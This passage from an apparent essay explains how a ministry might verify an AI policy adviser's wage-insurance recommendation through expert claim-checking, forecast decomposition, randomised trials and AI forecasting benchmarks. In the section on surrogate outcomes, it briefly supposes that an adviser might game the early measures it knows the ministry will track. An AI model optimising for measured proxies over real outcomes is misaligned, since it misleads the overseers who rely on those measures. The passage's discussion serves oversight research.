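Ruling out an answer gives less information than naming the right one. In this example, the ministry needs about 2.4 replies that rule out a cause to match the precision of one that names the right cause. With 16 possible causes and an AI that is right 20% of the time, the ministry would need 71. On one set of exam questions, Yin and colleagues made three estimates from 300 replies each. The estimates averaged 77.0%, close to the 78.0% that the full answer key gave, but they varied, with a standard deviation of over 12 points.

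Yin and colleagues generated the specialists' replies from known answers, so they did not test how often real specialists make mistakes. Real causes also overlap. If illness closes a factory, the economist and the epidemiologist might each say the case belongs to the other's field. The method needs many similar cases with a fixed list of answers, so it works better for testing an adviser than for checking one recommendation. For a single recommendation, the ministry can still ask each specialist to look for errors in her own field. A lawyer who can't assess the employment forecast may see at once that the scheme breaks discrimination law.

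### Checking long reports

Experts miss most of the errors in long documents even when AI is not involved. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a trial in which 221 reviewers for a medical journal found on average two of eight weaknesses that researchers had planted in a manuscript. In another trial, 68% of 203 reviewers did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

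AI-written research reports seem no easier to check. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in such reports on their own subjects. The researchers hid test claims with known answers among the others, and the specialists judged only 60.8% of these correctly. About four in five test claims were false, so most of the specialists' mistakes were accepting false claims.

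The specialists did much better as referees. When an AI checker disagreed with a specialist's verdict, it gave its reasons, and the specialist decided whether they were better than the existing ones. This raised accuracy to 80% in the first round, compared with about 73% for the AI alone. Two more rounds with stronger checkers raised it to 90.9%. In the first round, specialists who had been right accepted the AI's wrong verdict about one time in six, and when both had been wrong, the specialists never reached the right verdict. Some of the gain may come from looking at a disputed claim again. Still, these specialists resisted bad advice better than Recchia's results would suggest, probably because they knew the subject and had their own reasons to compare with the AI's.

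Access to the adviser's working records also helps reviewers find errors. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, planted errors in an AI-written paper and gave reviewers an hour to find them. Reviewers with the paper and code found an average of 0.25 planted errors each, while those who could also question an AI auditor with access to the full research record found 3.50. Each group had only four people, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. In a separate test without human reviewers, AI auditors scored 0.97 out of 1 at identifying false claims when they had the record and 0.27 when they had only the report. A ministry should therefore ask for the adviser's data, code and logs along with its report.

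AI checkers also miss some kinds of error. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer caught 71, and all the reviewers together caught 93. The seven they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Ought's judges also had trouble noticing omissions. Litvak did not count false alarms, so using every reviewer might also produce many mistaken objections.

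The way the ministry splits a report into claims also matters. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers by nine AI research agents and found that most unsupported numbers were real values attached to the wrong experiment or measure. An official who checks only that a number appears in the source will accept almost all of these errors. In *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* (2026), an AI checker did better with small questions aimed at likely weaknesses. When it did not split up its task, it tended to solve the whole problem again and make the same mistakes as the original system.

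Huang and colleagues needed over 400 hours of expert work for 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim. At that rate, a report with 300 claims would take one specialist more than three weeks of full-time work.

### Splitting a forecast

Forecasters often break a question into parts and multiply the answers. In *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), MacGregor and Armstrong reanalysed two earlier studies and found that this method improved estimates on nine problems about extreme and uncertain quantities, but not on six others. They then ran experiments with 280 people, and the method again helped with extreme, uncertain quantities.

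The cost of wage insurance may be such a quantity. If a million people lose their jobs each year, 30% of them claim, and each gets $100 a week for 40 weeks, the scheme costs $1.2 billion a year. Few officials could guess that figure directly, but they can discuss each part of it. Errors in the parts may cancel. If one part is 20% too high and another is 20% too low, the total is 4% too low. But *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* warns that multiplication is especially sensitive to errors in the same direction. If the adviser's figures for the share who claim, the weekly payment and the number of weeks are each 20% too low, its estimate is about half the true cost.

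Splitting a probability into parts is more doubtful. The review *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* cites several critics who argue that multiplying the parts reliably makes events look too unlikely. Suppose the adviser says that at least 52% of jobless people will be back in work within a year if the economy avoids recession, the scheme starts on time and employers don't cut wages. If each condition has an 80% chance and they are independent, multiplying them gives a 51% chance of that outcome. But a boom could push re-employment above 52% even if the scheme started late, and the calculation leaves out that possibility.

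In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), an AI agent writes up to five subquestions, and other agents forecast them without knowing the main question. The first agent then uses their forecasts as evidence for its own instead of multiplying them. Because the other agents don't know the main question, they can't adjust their answers to suit it. This seems a useful precaution whether or not it makes the final forecast more accurate.

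Splitting a claim can also help a ministry decide what to check. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) asks models to name the factual questions on which a forecast depends and to give two opposing premises for each. Officials could ask for the re-employment forecast under each premise. If it stays at 53% in both cases, they can spend their time checking other questions.

### The wage-insurance report in pieces

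Officials with no labour economist could check at least five of the report's claims.

| Claim | How to check it |
| --- | --- |
| Half of jobless people now find work within a year | Look up the latest survey figure and confirm that it covers the same people and the same period |
| A foreign scheme raised re-employment by three percentage points | Open the evaluation and confirm that the number measures this outcome and not another one |
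| The report covers all published evaluations of such schemes | Have someone who has not seen the report compile a separate list, and compare the two |
| Tax records show each person's old and new wage, so the state can calculate the top-up | Ask the officials who keep the records |
| The scheme would cost $1.2 billion a year on the stated assumptions | Redo the multiplication, then vary each assumption |

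An AI checker could first check the survey figure, the foreign evaluation and the multiplication, and refer anything it is unsure about to a person. The question about tax records should go straight to a person, because the answer may not be written down anywhere. The separate list of evaluations is meant to catch omissions, which both people and AI reviewers tend to miss.

Officials could not check the claim that employers will keep wage offers steady once every jobseeker has insurance. If no country has insured every jobseeker, no document shows how employers would respond, and splitting the claim further only produces more guesses about them. Officials also could not check the forecast that half of jobless people would still find work next year without the scheme.

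It is up to ministers to decide whether the extra jobs are worth $1.2 billion. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues argue that people remain the source of information about human values no matter how capable AI becomes, even if people find those values hard to state.

At least one official should also read the whole report, including the parts others have already approved, and ask what evidence is missing and whether the claims together support the conclusion.

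## Field trials: testing the policy on a small scale first

A ministry can test a recommendation without understanding how the AI system arrived at it. If people with wage insurance go back to work sooner than similar people without it, the scheme worked for that group, whether or not the modelling behind it was sound. A randomised trial can therefore test claims about how people will behave, which officials could not check by breaking the report into parts.

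The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright think people trust randomized controlled trials too much, but in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* they accept that trials need few assumptions and little prior knowledge, which helps to persuade a distrustful audience. In Washington, politicians whose programme gets a poor score from the Congressional Budget Office have a reason to support a trial, because the result might convince opponents who reject their arguments. A trial might similarly convince a minister who cannot follow an AI adviser's arguments.

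A trial mainly tests the causal claim in a recommendation, and leaves the forecast and the value judgement open.

### How many people a trial needs

The usual formula for the number of people in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares back in work without and with the scheme. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% if the scheme does nothing. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. For a rise from 50% to 53%, n is about 4,350.

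A smaller trial can miss a real effect or exaggerate it. With 1,000 people in each group, the ministry would detect a real three-point effect only about 27% of the time. The difference between the groups would have to be at least 4.4 points to be statistically significant, so any trial that detected the effect would overstate it by nearly half or more.

These figures assume that the ministry flips a coin for each person, which can overstate the benefit if insured people take jobs from uninsured ones. If the scheme created no jobs, but 51.5% of the insured and 48.5% of the uninsured found work, the trial would still show a three-point gain. Car theft seems to have shifted in a similar way when police began guarding 37 city blocks. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals*, a 2026 paper, estimates that thefts rose two or more blocks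 away. Using those blocks as the control group would have overstated the benefit of the guards.

The ministry can reduce the problem by assigning whole job centres, so that most insured and uninsured people look for work in different places. But people at one job centre share a local economy, so 200 of them provide less information than 200 people from across the country. The sample has to grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people per centre and ρ, the intra-cluster correlation, is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between centres. If ρ is 0.02 and m is 200, the factor is almost 5.

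| How the ministry assigns the scheme | Effect to detect | People per group | Centres per group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person by person | 3 points | 4,350 | – |
| Person by person | 1 point | 39,200 | – |
| By job centre, 200 people in each | 3 points | 21,700 | 109 |
| By job centre, 50 people in each | 3 points | 8,600 | 173 |

The larger trial would still cost little compared with the policy. Payments to the insured group would come to about $26 million, or 2% of the $1.2 billion a year that the national scheme would cost under the same assumptions.

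Trials are much worse at finding rare harms. If none of 4,350 insured people suffers a given serious harm, the true rate could still be about 1 in 1,450, because at that rate the trial would have a 5% chance of producing no cases. That rate would mean nearly 700 cases a year in a national scheme covering a million people.

### What happens when pilots grow

Effects often shrink when a government or a large organisation takes over a policy that did well in small trials.

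| Policy | Effect in early or smaller trials | Effect in government or at scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nudges, such as a simpler reminder letter | 8.7 percentage points | 1.4 percentage points |
| Contract teachers in Kenya | 0.18 SD under a charity | About zero under the government |
| Loans for seasonal migration in Bangladesh | 25 to 40 percentage points | At most 12 percentage points |

The nudge figures come from *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022), which compared trials in academic journals with 126 trials, covering 23 million people, run by two government nudge units in the United States. Selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70% of the gap in effect size. Journals tend to publish trials with statistically significant results, and small trials mostly produce such results when chance has inflated the effect. Most of the remaining gap comes from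 differences between the nudges. A minister whose AI adviser cites published trials should therefore expect a smaller effect than those trials reported, even if the adviser quotes every number correctly.

In Kenya, giving schools an extra teacher on a short contract raised pupils' test scores when a charity ran the programme, but not when the government did. Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, randomly divided 192 state primary schools into three groups. One group got a teacher from the charity World Vision, one got a teacher on identical terms from the government, and one got no extra teacher.

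Bold and colleagues found that the two groups of teachers differed too little to explain much of the gap. The government was planning to hire 18,000 contract teachers nationwide, and the teachers' union demanded permanent jobs for them. Teachers the government had hired were then less likely to believe that keeping their job depended on their performance. According to J-PAL's *The Effect of a Contract Teacher Program Scale-up on Student Learning*, they were also in class less often (63% of the time, compared with 73% for the charity's teachers) and waited longer for their pay. These explanations are more tentative than the main result, because nobody randomised the union's response.

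The government hired the 18,000 teachers four months after the pilot began, without waiting for the results. Their contracts could not be renewed, which removed the incentive to earn a renewal. The government also left out features that had worked in the pilot. In four schools where it had hired centrally, paid a higher salary and trained parents' committees to oversee the teacher, scores rose by 0.53 SD. Four schools are too few to rely on, but they suggest that the government could have run a version that worked.

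The Bangladeshi programme, No Lean Season, lent poor rural households enough for one member to travel to work elsewhere during the hungry months before harvest. About 35% of households normally sent someone. Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues (2023), in *Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale*, studied what happened when the programme grew from a few thousand households to over 150,000 a year. In 2018, the loans raised the share of households sending someone by 12 percentage points in the original pilot districts, but had no effect in neighbouring districts with similar households.

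Mitchell and colleagues mainly blame the loan officers' incentives. Their employer judged them by how many migration loans they made, and the safest customer was someone who already planned to migrate. The loan changed nothing for those households. In 2018, just over half of the households assigned to get an offer remembered getting one. The researchers estimate that officers put nearly twice as much effort into reaching willing borrowers who would have migrated anyway as into reaching those who needed the loan to migrate. A job centre with a target for the number of people it enrols in wage insurance could make the same mistake.

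They also tested for market-wide effects by giving no loans to some villages in areas that received many. If migrants had been competing for a fixed number of jobs, fewer people would have migrated from those villages, but slightly more did. So this scheme did not displace other workers. To learn whether wage insurance does, the ministry would have to vary the share of insured jobseekers from one area to another.

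Evidence Action's *We're Shutting Down No Lean Season, Our Seasonal Migration Program* gives two reasons for ending the programme in 2019. The programme's first full-scale trial had disappointing results, and the charity had cut ties with its local partner over bribery allegations, which an investigation could not confirm. The announcement also reports that a truck fell on a shelter and killed 13 sleeping workers. Five came from households in the programme, and four of those were under 18, although the rules required migrants to be adults. Evidence Action found no sign in three trials that the programme caused more teenagers to migrate. The two pilots had included only about 7,000 households, far too few to measure the risk of such a rare accident.

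### Whether a result holds somewhere else

A result has external validity if it also holds in another place, at another time or on another scale. Eva Vivalt (2020) collected evaluations of 20 kinds of development programme to see how well one study predicts another. Effects varied widely, and government programmes had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even among studies of similar size. Collins, in *Generalisability*, reports that one study correctly predicted the direction of a similar study's effect only 61% of the time, and that predictions of its size were typically off by about 249%. If the true effect in the new place were three points, the prediction would be off by more than seven.

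Some of this disagreement is chance, since small studies of a policy with a weak effect will point in different directions even if the effect is the same everywhere. *Do Prof Eva Vivalt's results show 'evidence-based' development isn't all it's cut out to be?* reports that the economist Rachel Glennerster considers the problem much smaller and doubts Vivalt's way of measuring it. Vivalt found that predictions improve considerably when they account for how the studies differ, including who ran the programme.

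Deaton and Cartwright explain that effects vary because a cause usually needs other conditions, which they call support factors. A television left on can burn down a house, but only if the wiring is faulty and something nearby can catch fire. Cash payments to parents who take their children to a clinic can't improve health where no clinic exists. Deaton and Cartwright cite 29 estimates of what conditional cash payments do to school attendance, which range from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 38. Wage insurance probably has support factors too, such as vacancies for lower-paid jobs that a laid-off machinist could do.

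In an example from Bertrand Russell, a farmer feeds a chicken every morning. The chicken expects to be fed again on Christmas Day, but the farmer kills it instead. The chicken's mistake was not knowing why the farmer fed it, so a randomised trial of his visits would have led the chicken to the same conclusion.

For a ministry with an AI adviser, the most serious limit of trials is that the results may not apply elsewhere. The ministry ran a trial because it couldn't follow the adviser's reasoning, but it needs some reasoning to know where else the result applies. It can reduce this need by making the trial resemble the eventual policy. It could draw the job centres at random from the whole country instead of asking for volunteers, and have ordinary staff run the scheme on an ordinary budget. The ministry would then have to extrapolate only to later years and to full coverage. It could also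 ask the AI adviser to predict where the scheme will fail, and include some of those places in the trial.

Deaton and Cartwright also criticise how people interpret the result within the trial itself. They write the difference between the groups' average outcomes as

Ȳ₁ − Ȳ₀ = β̄ + (S̄₁ − S̄₀),

where β̄ is the average effect of the policy on the people who got it. S̄₁ and S̄₀ are the combined influence of everything else on each group. Randomisation makes the last bracket zero on average over many repeats of the trial, but not in any single one. This is true, and it is the error that the sample-size formula is designed to control. With 4,350 people in each group, the imbalance is typically about one percentage point. The average can also hide losers. A three-point gain could mean that the scheme got six people in every hundred into work and kept three out of it.

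Guido Imbens, in his comments on Deaton and Cartwright's paper, is more optimistic than they are about how researchers use trials in practice. Basu (2018), in *The trials of randomized control*, goes further than Deaton and Cartwright and argues that trials describe the past and cannot guide policy by themselves. He imagines that you are one of the few humans in a village of reptiles. A perfect trial there finds that an injection cures flu, while a badly run study of humans nearby finds that it sometimes kills. Any sensible person would follow the bad study. Basu concludes that applying a result elsewhere always takes "reasoned intuition", and that more trials cannot replace it because some people will always be untested.

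Basu's conclusion is worrying for a government that has replaced its economists with AI systems, because such a government would have less experience to draw on. But trials can still answer some questions about external validity. Bold and colleagues randomly assigned which organisation ran a programme to test whether its results would hold under a different one, and learned more than they could have from intuition.

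### Outcomes that take years to appear

Some policies take decades to show their full effect. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, propose a way to estimate slow outcomes from fast ones. Suppose the ministry cares about earnings over ten years but has only one year of trial results. It would proceed in three steps:

1. Use older records to work out how ten-year earnings depend on early outcomes, such as having a job and a certain wage after one year.
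2. Use that relationship to predict the ten-year earnings of everyone in the trial. This prediction is the surrogate index.
3. Compare the average prediction in the insured and uninsured groups.

Suppose the ministry predicts ten-year earnings using only whether people have a job after a year. In the old records, people with a job at that point went on to earn an average of $300,000 over ten years, and people without one earned $200,000. The ministry would then predict that a rise of three percentage points in re-employment increases earnings by an average of 0.03 × $100,000, or $3,000 per person.

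The method assumes that the policy affects the long-term outcome only through the early ones. In symbols, Y ⊥ W | S, where Y is ten-year earnings, W is whether someone had insurance and S is the set of early outcomes. Wage insurance could easily violate this assumption, because it encourages people to take lower-paid jobs. Suppose the three extra people in work per hundred gain only $30,000 each over ten years, and the 50 who would have found work anyway lose $2,000 each by settling for a worse job. Averaged over all hundred people, that is a gain of $900 and a loss of $1,000, so the policy leaves them $100 worse off, when the index predicted a gain of $3,000. Including first-year wages in S would capture some of this loss, but not a promotion missed five years later.

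Athey and colleagues also assume that the two groups in the trial are comparable, and that the past relationship between early and later outcomes still holds for them. Another risk is that an AI adviser with information about which early outcomes the ministry will measure may recommend whatever improves them most, including policies that don't raise later earnings. The ministry should therefore keep following both groups after its first decision.

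A different problem arises when an algorithm estimates an outcome that has already happened. For example, researchers sometimes use satellite images to estimate where fires occurred, then compare the estimates between places with and without a policy to see whether it reduced fires. *Program Evaluation with Remotely Sensed Outcomes* (2024) shows that the usual method can reverse the sign of the effect. If the images contain no information about fires, the method gives a confident estimate of no effect, whatever the policy actually did.

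### Staged roll-outs and predicted control groups

A government that has decided to introduce a policy everywhere but cannot do it all at once can draw lots for the order. If half the job centres start wage insurance this January and half next January, the second half serves as a control group for a year. Nobody misses out permanently, which makes this design easier to defend in parliament. Its main weakness is that the comparison ends when the last centres join, so it provides little evidence about later years. People in the late areas might also put off taking a job until the scheme reaches them, which would make the scheme look more effective than it is.

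If a region adopted the policy without being chosen by lot, researchers can still predict what would have happened there without it. One method, synthetic control, compares the region with a weighted average of other regions that closely matched its past employment. Suppose the method predicts 50% re-employment and the region reaches 53%. The ministry still needs to know how wrong such predictions usually are. *Unit-Level Conformal Inference for Panel Counterfactuals* (2026) describes a check in which researchers repeat the prediction for each region without the policy, as if that region had adopted it. If the predictions for 19 such regions all miss by less than three percentage points, chance alone would make the gap in the region with the policy the largest of the 20 only one time in 20. The method assumes that the policy does not affect the other regions.

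Researchers can also use earlier data, instead of a current control group, to predict what would have happened without the policy. This avoids the contaminated controls that arose with car theft, but a recession could look like an effect of the policy. Doctors use a similar method when they compare patients on a new treatment with a model's prediction for the old one. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (2025) warns that researchers mostly cannot test the assumptions behind this method. They can gain some confidence by checking the model's predictions on similar patients who did not get the new treatment.

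An AI adviser could make these predictions too, but the ministry would then be relying on the same modelling it could not follow. The ministry should at least test the adviser by having it predict re-employment in regions without the scheme and measuring its errors.

A model trained on past trials can also predict the effects of untried policies. *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2026) applies this method to 2,226 advertising experiments at Meta. The model's predictions led to a different decision from a trial's result in only 8% to 12% of campaigns. No government has thousands of trials of similar labour-market policies, so this method is more promising for reminder letters than for wage insurance.

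### Policies that an AI system designed

Researchers have tested a few AI-designed rules on people, mostly in games. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Raphael Koster and colleagues at DeepMind had people play an online investment game in groups of four. Players started with unequal sums and chose how much to put into a shared fund, which grew before a rule divided it among them. An AI system designed one rule to win votes, practising on simulated players that imitated people. Real players then tried the AI's rule and one designed by people, and voted for the one they preferred.

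The AI's rule won the majority of votes. It paid players according to the share of their starting funds they gave, which helped the poorer players, and it returned little to those who gave little. The players could judge the rule by playing under it, without understanding the neural network. They also made part of the value judgement themselves by voting for the division they preferred.

In a 2025 follow-up, Koster and colleagues trained an AI system to share out a common resource so that players would keep contributing to it. They then studied what the system did and wrote a simpler rule that worked similarly and that people could understand. Players preferred the simpler rule. A ministry could try the same with an AI-designed benefit, and use a trial to measure how much less effective the simpler version is.

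These games lasted minutes and involved small sums. They included no employers who could cut wages and no union that could object, although reactions like these mattered in Kenya. A majority vote can also favour a rule that treats a minority badly.

There is less evidence from real public services. *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion* (2026) reports an experiment with personalised recommendations in New York City's high school admissions. The estimated effect on students was positive, roughly 0.05 to 0.06 in all 16 versions of a linear model. These results are encouraging about how students respond, but they do not show whether the recommendations improved the system as a whole. Recommendations that send many students to the same schools mainly lengthen the queue for places, and the paper does not report effects on whole schools because the necessary data were incomplete.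 Long-term results were not yet available either.

### Policies that cannot be piloted

A central bank can't try a new monetary regime in one town. The town would share its currency with the rest of the country, so people would borrow wherever interest rates were lowest. Much of the effect also depends on people expecting the new regime to last, and nobody would expect that of an experiment.

Border closures in a pandemic are hard to test because a closed border only works if it has few gaps. Closing a random half of the airports would reveal little about closing all of them, since travellers would use the other half. Speed is another problem, because infections that double every week grow more than a thousandfold in ten weeks, and a normal trial would take much longer than that to produce results.

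Governments can sometimes test a single constitutional rule, even though a country can't live under two constitutions at once. Basu describes a 1992 amendment in India that reserved the leadership of a third of village councils for women, with the villages chosen by lottery. The lottery let researchers compare councils fairly, and they found that those led by women provided better public goods, especially water. Basu doubts that the result would hold in another society.

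When a government cannot test a whole policy on a small scale, it can still test some of the assumptions behind the recommendation. Before closing its borders, for example, it could run a trial to find out how many people obey a quarantine order. The trial would not test the largest effects of closing the borders, so the government would have to rely more on the AI's record and on attempts to find faults in its argument.

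### Whether governments act on the results

Even a successful trial may not change what a government does. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 trials that 30 American cities had run with a nudge unit. Two to six years later, the cities were using the tested message in only 27% of cases, even though the changes to letters and emails were cheap and the cities had helped to design them.

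The strength of the evidence made little difference. Cities adopted 30% of the messages that had clearly worked and 25% of those that had appeared to backfire. Adoption depended much more on whether the city had been sending a similar message before the trial. Cities adopted 67% (14 of 21) of the messages when they had, and 12% (6 of 52) when researchers and officials had created a new message for the trial. When a city didn't adopt a new message, it usually stopped sending anything. The gap between the two groups was 55 percentage points, whereas academics and nudge-unit staff had expected 11.

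DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this mainly to inertia. Changing the wording of a letter that already goes out every month is easy, but a new letter needs staff and a budget. City employees said it would help most if their leaders made adoption a priority, and they rated stronger evidence among the least helpful changes. The researchers estimate that the cities got only a third of the improvement that adopting every effective message would have brought.

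DellaVigna and colleagues cite research from other settings, which found that China's government extended 54% of 633 regional policy experiments to the whole country, and that 24% of 41 development projects with American aid funding went on to reach more than a million people.

A ministry that tests wage insurance through a temporary office could find that the insurance works and still let it lapse. The ministry would do better to run the trial through its existing benefit system. Before the trial starts, it could also publish the smallest effect that would justify a national scheme and set aside the money to pay for that scheme.

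## Forecasting tests: the adviser's record on questions that have been settled

A ministry that must decide before any trial could finish can still test how well its AI adviser predicts the results of trials run by others. It asks the system to forecast those results and compares the forecasts with what the researchers found. The test is fair only if the results are newer than the system's training data, since the system could otherwise have already learned them.

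### Forecasts from study plans

Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, tested six AI models in this way. Economists often register a plan before they have results, describing the treatment, the participants and the outcomes they will measure. The test turned these plans into forecasts and scored them:

1. One AI model reads the plan and writes questions about the results, such as how much a new pricing scheme will change the share of a shop's visitors who buy something. Another model reviews the questions.
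2. The forecasting model gets the plan and the questions, with no access to the internet. It gives the effect it expects and a range that should contain the reported result 80% of the time.
3. A separate step extracts the results from the finished paper and matches them to the questions, without using the forecasts.
4. The final score converts each error to standard deviations and gives every paper equal weight.

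The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers, all first released in 2026. GPT-6 Astra, the newest model, forecast only the 862 questions from the 21 papers released since May, because its knowledge runs to the end of April.

| Forecast | Median error | Average error | Average squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 SD | 0.098 SD | 0.021 |
| Average result of the other papers | 0.082 SD | 0.122 SD | 0.035 |
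| No effect, every time | – | – | 0.040 |
| Pooled results of similar studies (older sample) | 0.093 SD | 0.170 SD | 0.095 |

The last row is only a rough comparison because it comes from the development programmes in Vivalt's 2020 study of how well results generalise.

For re-employment, where the SD is 0.5, an error of 0.053 SD is about 2.7 percentage points. A typical error would therefore be nearly as large as the three-point gain that the AI adviser predicted from wage insurance.

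Part of that error comes from chance variation in the trial results. On the questions where Vivalt could subtract this variation, Astra's average squared error was 0.0145. A randomised trial with n people in each group has an expected squared error of about 2/n in these units, so by this measure the forecasts were about as accurate as trials with 140 people in each group, while the ministry's own trial needs 4,350. A few papers with very large errors dominate the average, so most forecasts were better than this comparison suggests. Still, forecasts this accurate are more useful for deciding which of 50 ideas deserve a trial than for detecting a three-point effect.

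The models also estimated their uncertainty fairly well. For five of the six, the 80% range contained the reported result between 74.7% and 82.9% of the time, and chance could explain the differences from 80%. For GPT-5.1, the weakest forecaster, the figure was only 65.3%. Forecasts with wider ranges tended to have larger errors, so a ministry can use the width to decide what to test. If the adviser's range for wage insurance runs from a one-point fall to a seven-point rise, a trial is probably worth the money.

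A model could forecast well because it had already seen the results. Vivalt excluded a paper if any of its findings had appeared before the test period, even in a talk abstract or on an author's CV. The models also had to report any result they remembered. They reported none from the papers that passed the screening, but some from papers that had failed it. Every model still beat the average of the other papers after Vivalt removed up to half the sample, starting with the papers that model had forecast best. Leaks are therefore unlikely to explain much of the accuracy, though some researchers may have revised their plans after seeing early results.

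The choice of studies is a bigger limitation. The AI wrote 14,103 questions, but only about one in ten reached the main sample, mostly because the papers reported no result that clearly answered the others. Vivalt also favoured studies with detailed plans, and forecasts tended to be better when the plans were longer. A one-page proposal for wage insurance has less detail, so before asking for a forecast, the ministry would do well to write down who qualifies, how much they get, for how long, and what it will measure.

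### Whether people forecast any better

Vivalt did not ask people to forecast the same 1,459 results, so her study doesn't show whether a ministry should prefer the AI's forecasts to an economist's. She cites studies in which human forecasts had predictive power but also systematic errors, including her earlier work with Stefano DellaVigna, *Forecasting Social Science* (2025), which covers 100 projects. In one such error, experts greatly underestimated the adoption gap in the nudge-unit study.

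Two studies compared GPT-4, an older model, with human forecasters. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 treatment effects in all. They had GPT-4 simulate how such people would respond to each version of the survey, and took the difference between versions as the predicted effect. The predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.85, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did. *Nature* published a later version of the study in 2026. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, tested forecasts for one large study of emotions and gender. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the results at 0.89, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 human experts and 0.07 for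 the older GPT-3.5.

These correlations are impressive, but they don't measure whether the predicted effects are the right size. An adviser that predicted every effect to be five times too large would still have a correlation of 1. A ministry weighing $1.2 billion a year against three percentage points needs to know whether the effect is three points or fifteen.

### What a match with human data establishes

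Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, compared GPT-4's predictions for the 70 experiments with a forecast of no effect. The raw predictions had an average squared error only 10% below that of always predicting zero. When they rescaled the predictions using a factor estimated from the other experiments, the reduction rose to 66%. GPT-4 was much better at ranking the effects than at judging their size, and anyone with enough past results can partly correct the errors in size.

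They also examined a common test of whether a simulation "matches" people. A simulated effect passes if the data show with some confidence that it is within a set margin of the human effect, here 0.20 SD. GPT-4 passed on 58 of 156 comparisons. But a forecast of zero effect would have passed on 42 of those 58, and a simulation that ignored the treatment, with the same random noise as GPT-4, would have passed on about 61 of the 156. The evidence that GPT-4 was responding to the treatments is the 16 comparisons where it passed and the forecast of zero failed, because noise alone would have produced only one or two of these.

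The wage-insurance trial shows how little a match can mean. The trial had 4,350 people in each group and measured a gain of three points, so any fixed forecast between a five-point fall and an eleven-point rise would count as a match at 0.20 SD. A forecast of no effect would easily pass, even though the ministry wants to find out whether the scheme has any effect.

Realistic answers from simulated people are even weaker evidence. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, April 2026) reports simulations of 59,508 people from 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment with 11 messages about climate change. Three small, older AI models predicted individual answers about as well as simple regressions, but their estimates of the messages' effects were off by about nine percentage points on average, compared with a little over four for the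 regressions. The prompt that made the answers most realistic made the effect estimates worse in eight of nine cases.

The errors were larger for people's actions than for their beliefs. Among real participants, belief in climate change was only weakly correlated with environmental action (0.11). In one model's simulations the correlation was between 0.39 and 0.75, depending on the prompt, so the model exaggerated how closely people's actions follow their beliefs. Wage insurance works only if it changes what people do, so a simulated survey in which jobseekers like the idea would be poor evidence that they will take lower-paid jobs.

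Vivalt's test largely avoids these problems because it scores forecasts of the size of each effect and compares them with a forecast of zero. GPT-6 Astra's average squared error was 47% lower than the zero forecast's, with no rescaling. That is good evidence of skill, though it comes from only 21 papers.

### The dispute over superforecasters

The recommendation also depends on how the economy will do next year, whatever the ministry decides. The usual human standard for forecasts of world events is the superforecaster, a person with an exceptionally good record across many earlier questions. ForecastBench, an ongoing test by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half its questions come from published data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

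In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems' scores on the test were no longer statistically distinguishable from those of superforecasters. The best system came from the company Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the one observed would occur by chance about 41% of the time. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on the market questions. The institute added that its latest superforecaster predictions dated from 2024, and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

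Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems kept improving while the human forecasts they were compared with stayed the same. The superforecasters had made their predictions in July 2024, working mostly alone and with little chance to revise them. Superforecasters normally discuss and update their forecasts, and Good Judgment cites randomised research in which teams consistently beat individuals. The company sells superforecasting services, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute concedes the main point about the date in its own caveats.

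Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on decisions by the Federal Reserve, in which an AI system did about as well as market prices. Before the rate cut of September 2025, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, the market in the low 90s and the AI at one point below 90%. The superforecasters were right, but one event is weak evidence that they forecast better, because a forecast of 100% gives the actual outcome only 1.1 times the probability that a forecast of 90% does.

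### The price in the question

The more serious objection is that the market questions may not measure a forecaster's own judgment, because ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price, which already sums up what traders believe. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 423,396 forecasts, calculates what a forecaster would score by copying the market price. ForecastBench converts the Brier score into an index, 100 × (1 − √Brier), on which a forecaster who always says 50% gets 50 and a perfect forecaster gets 100.

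| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
| --- | --- |
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
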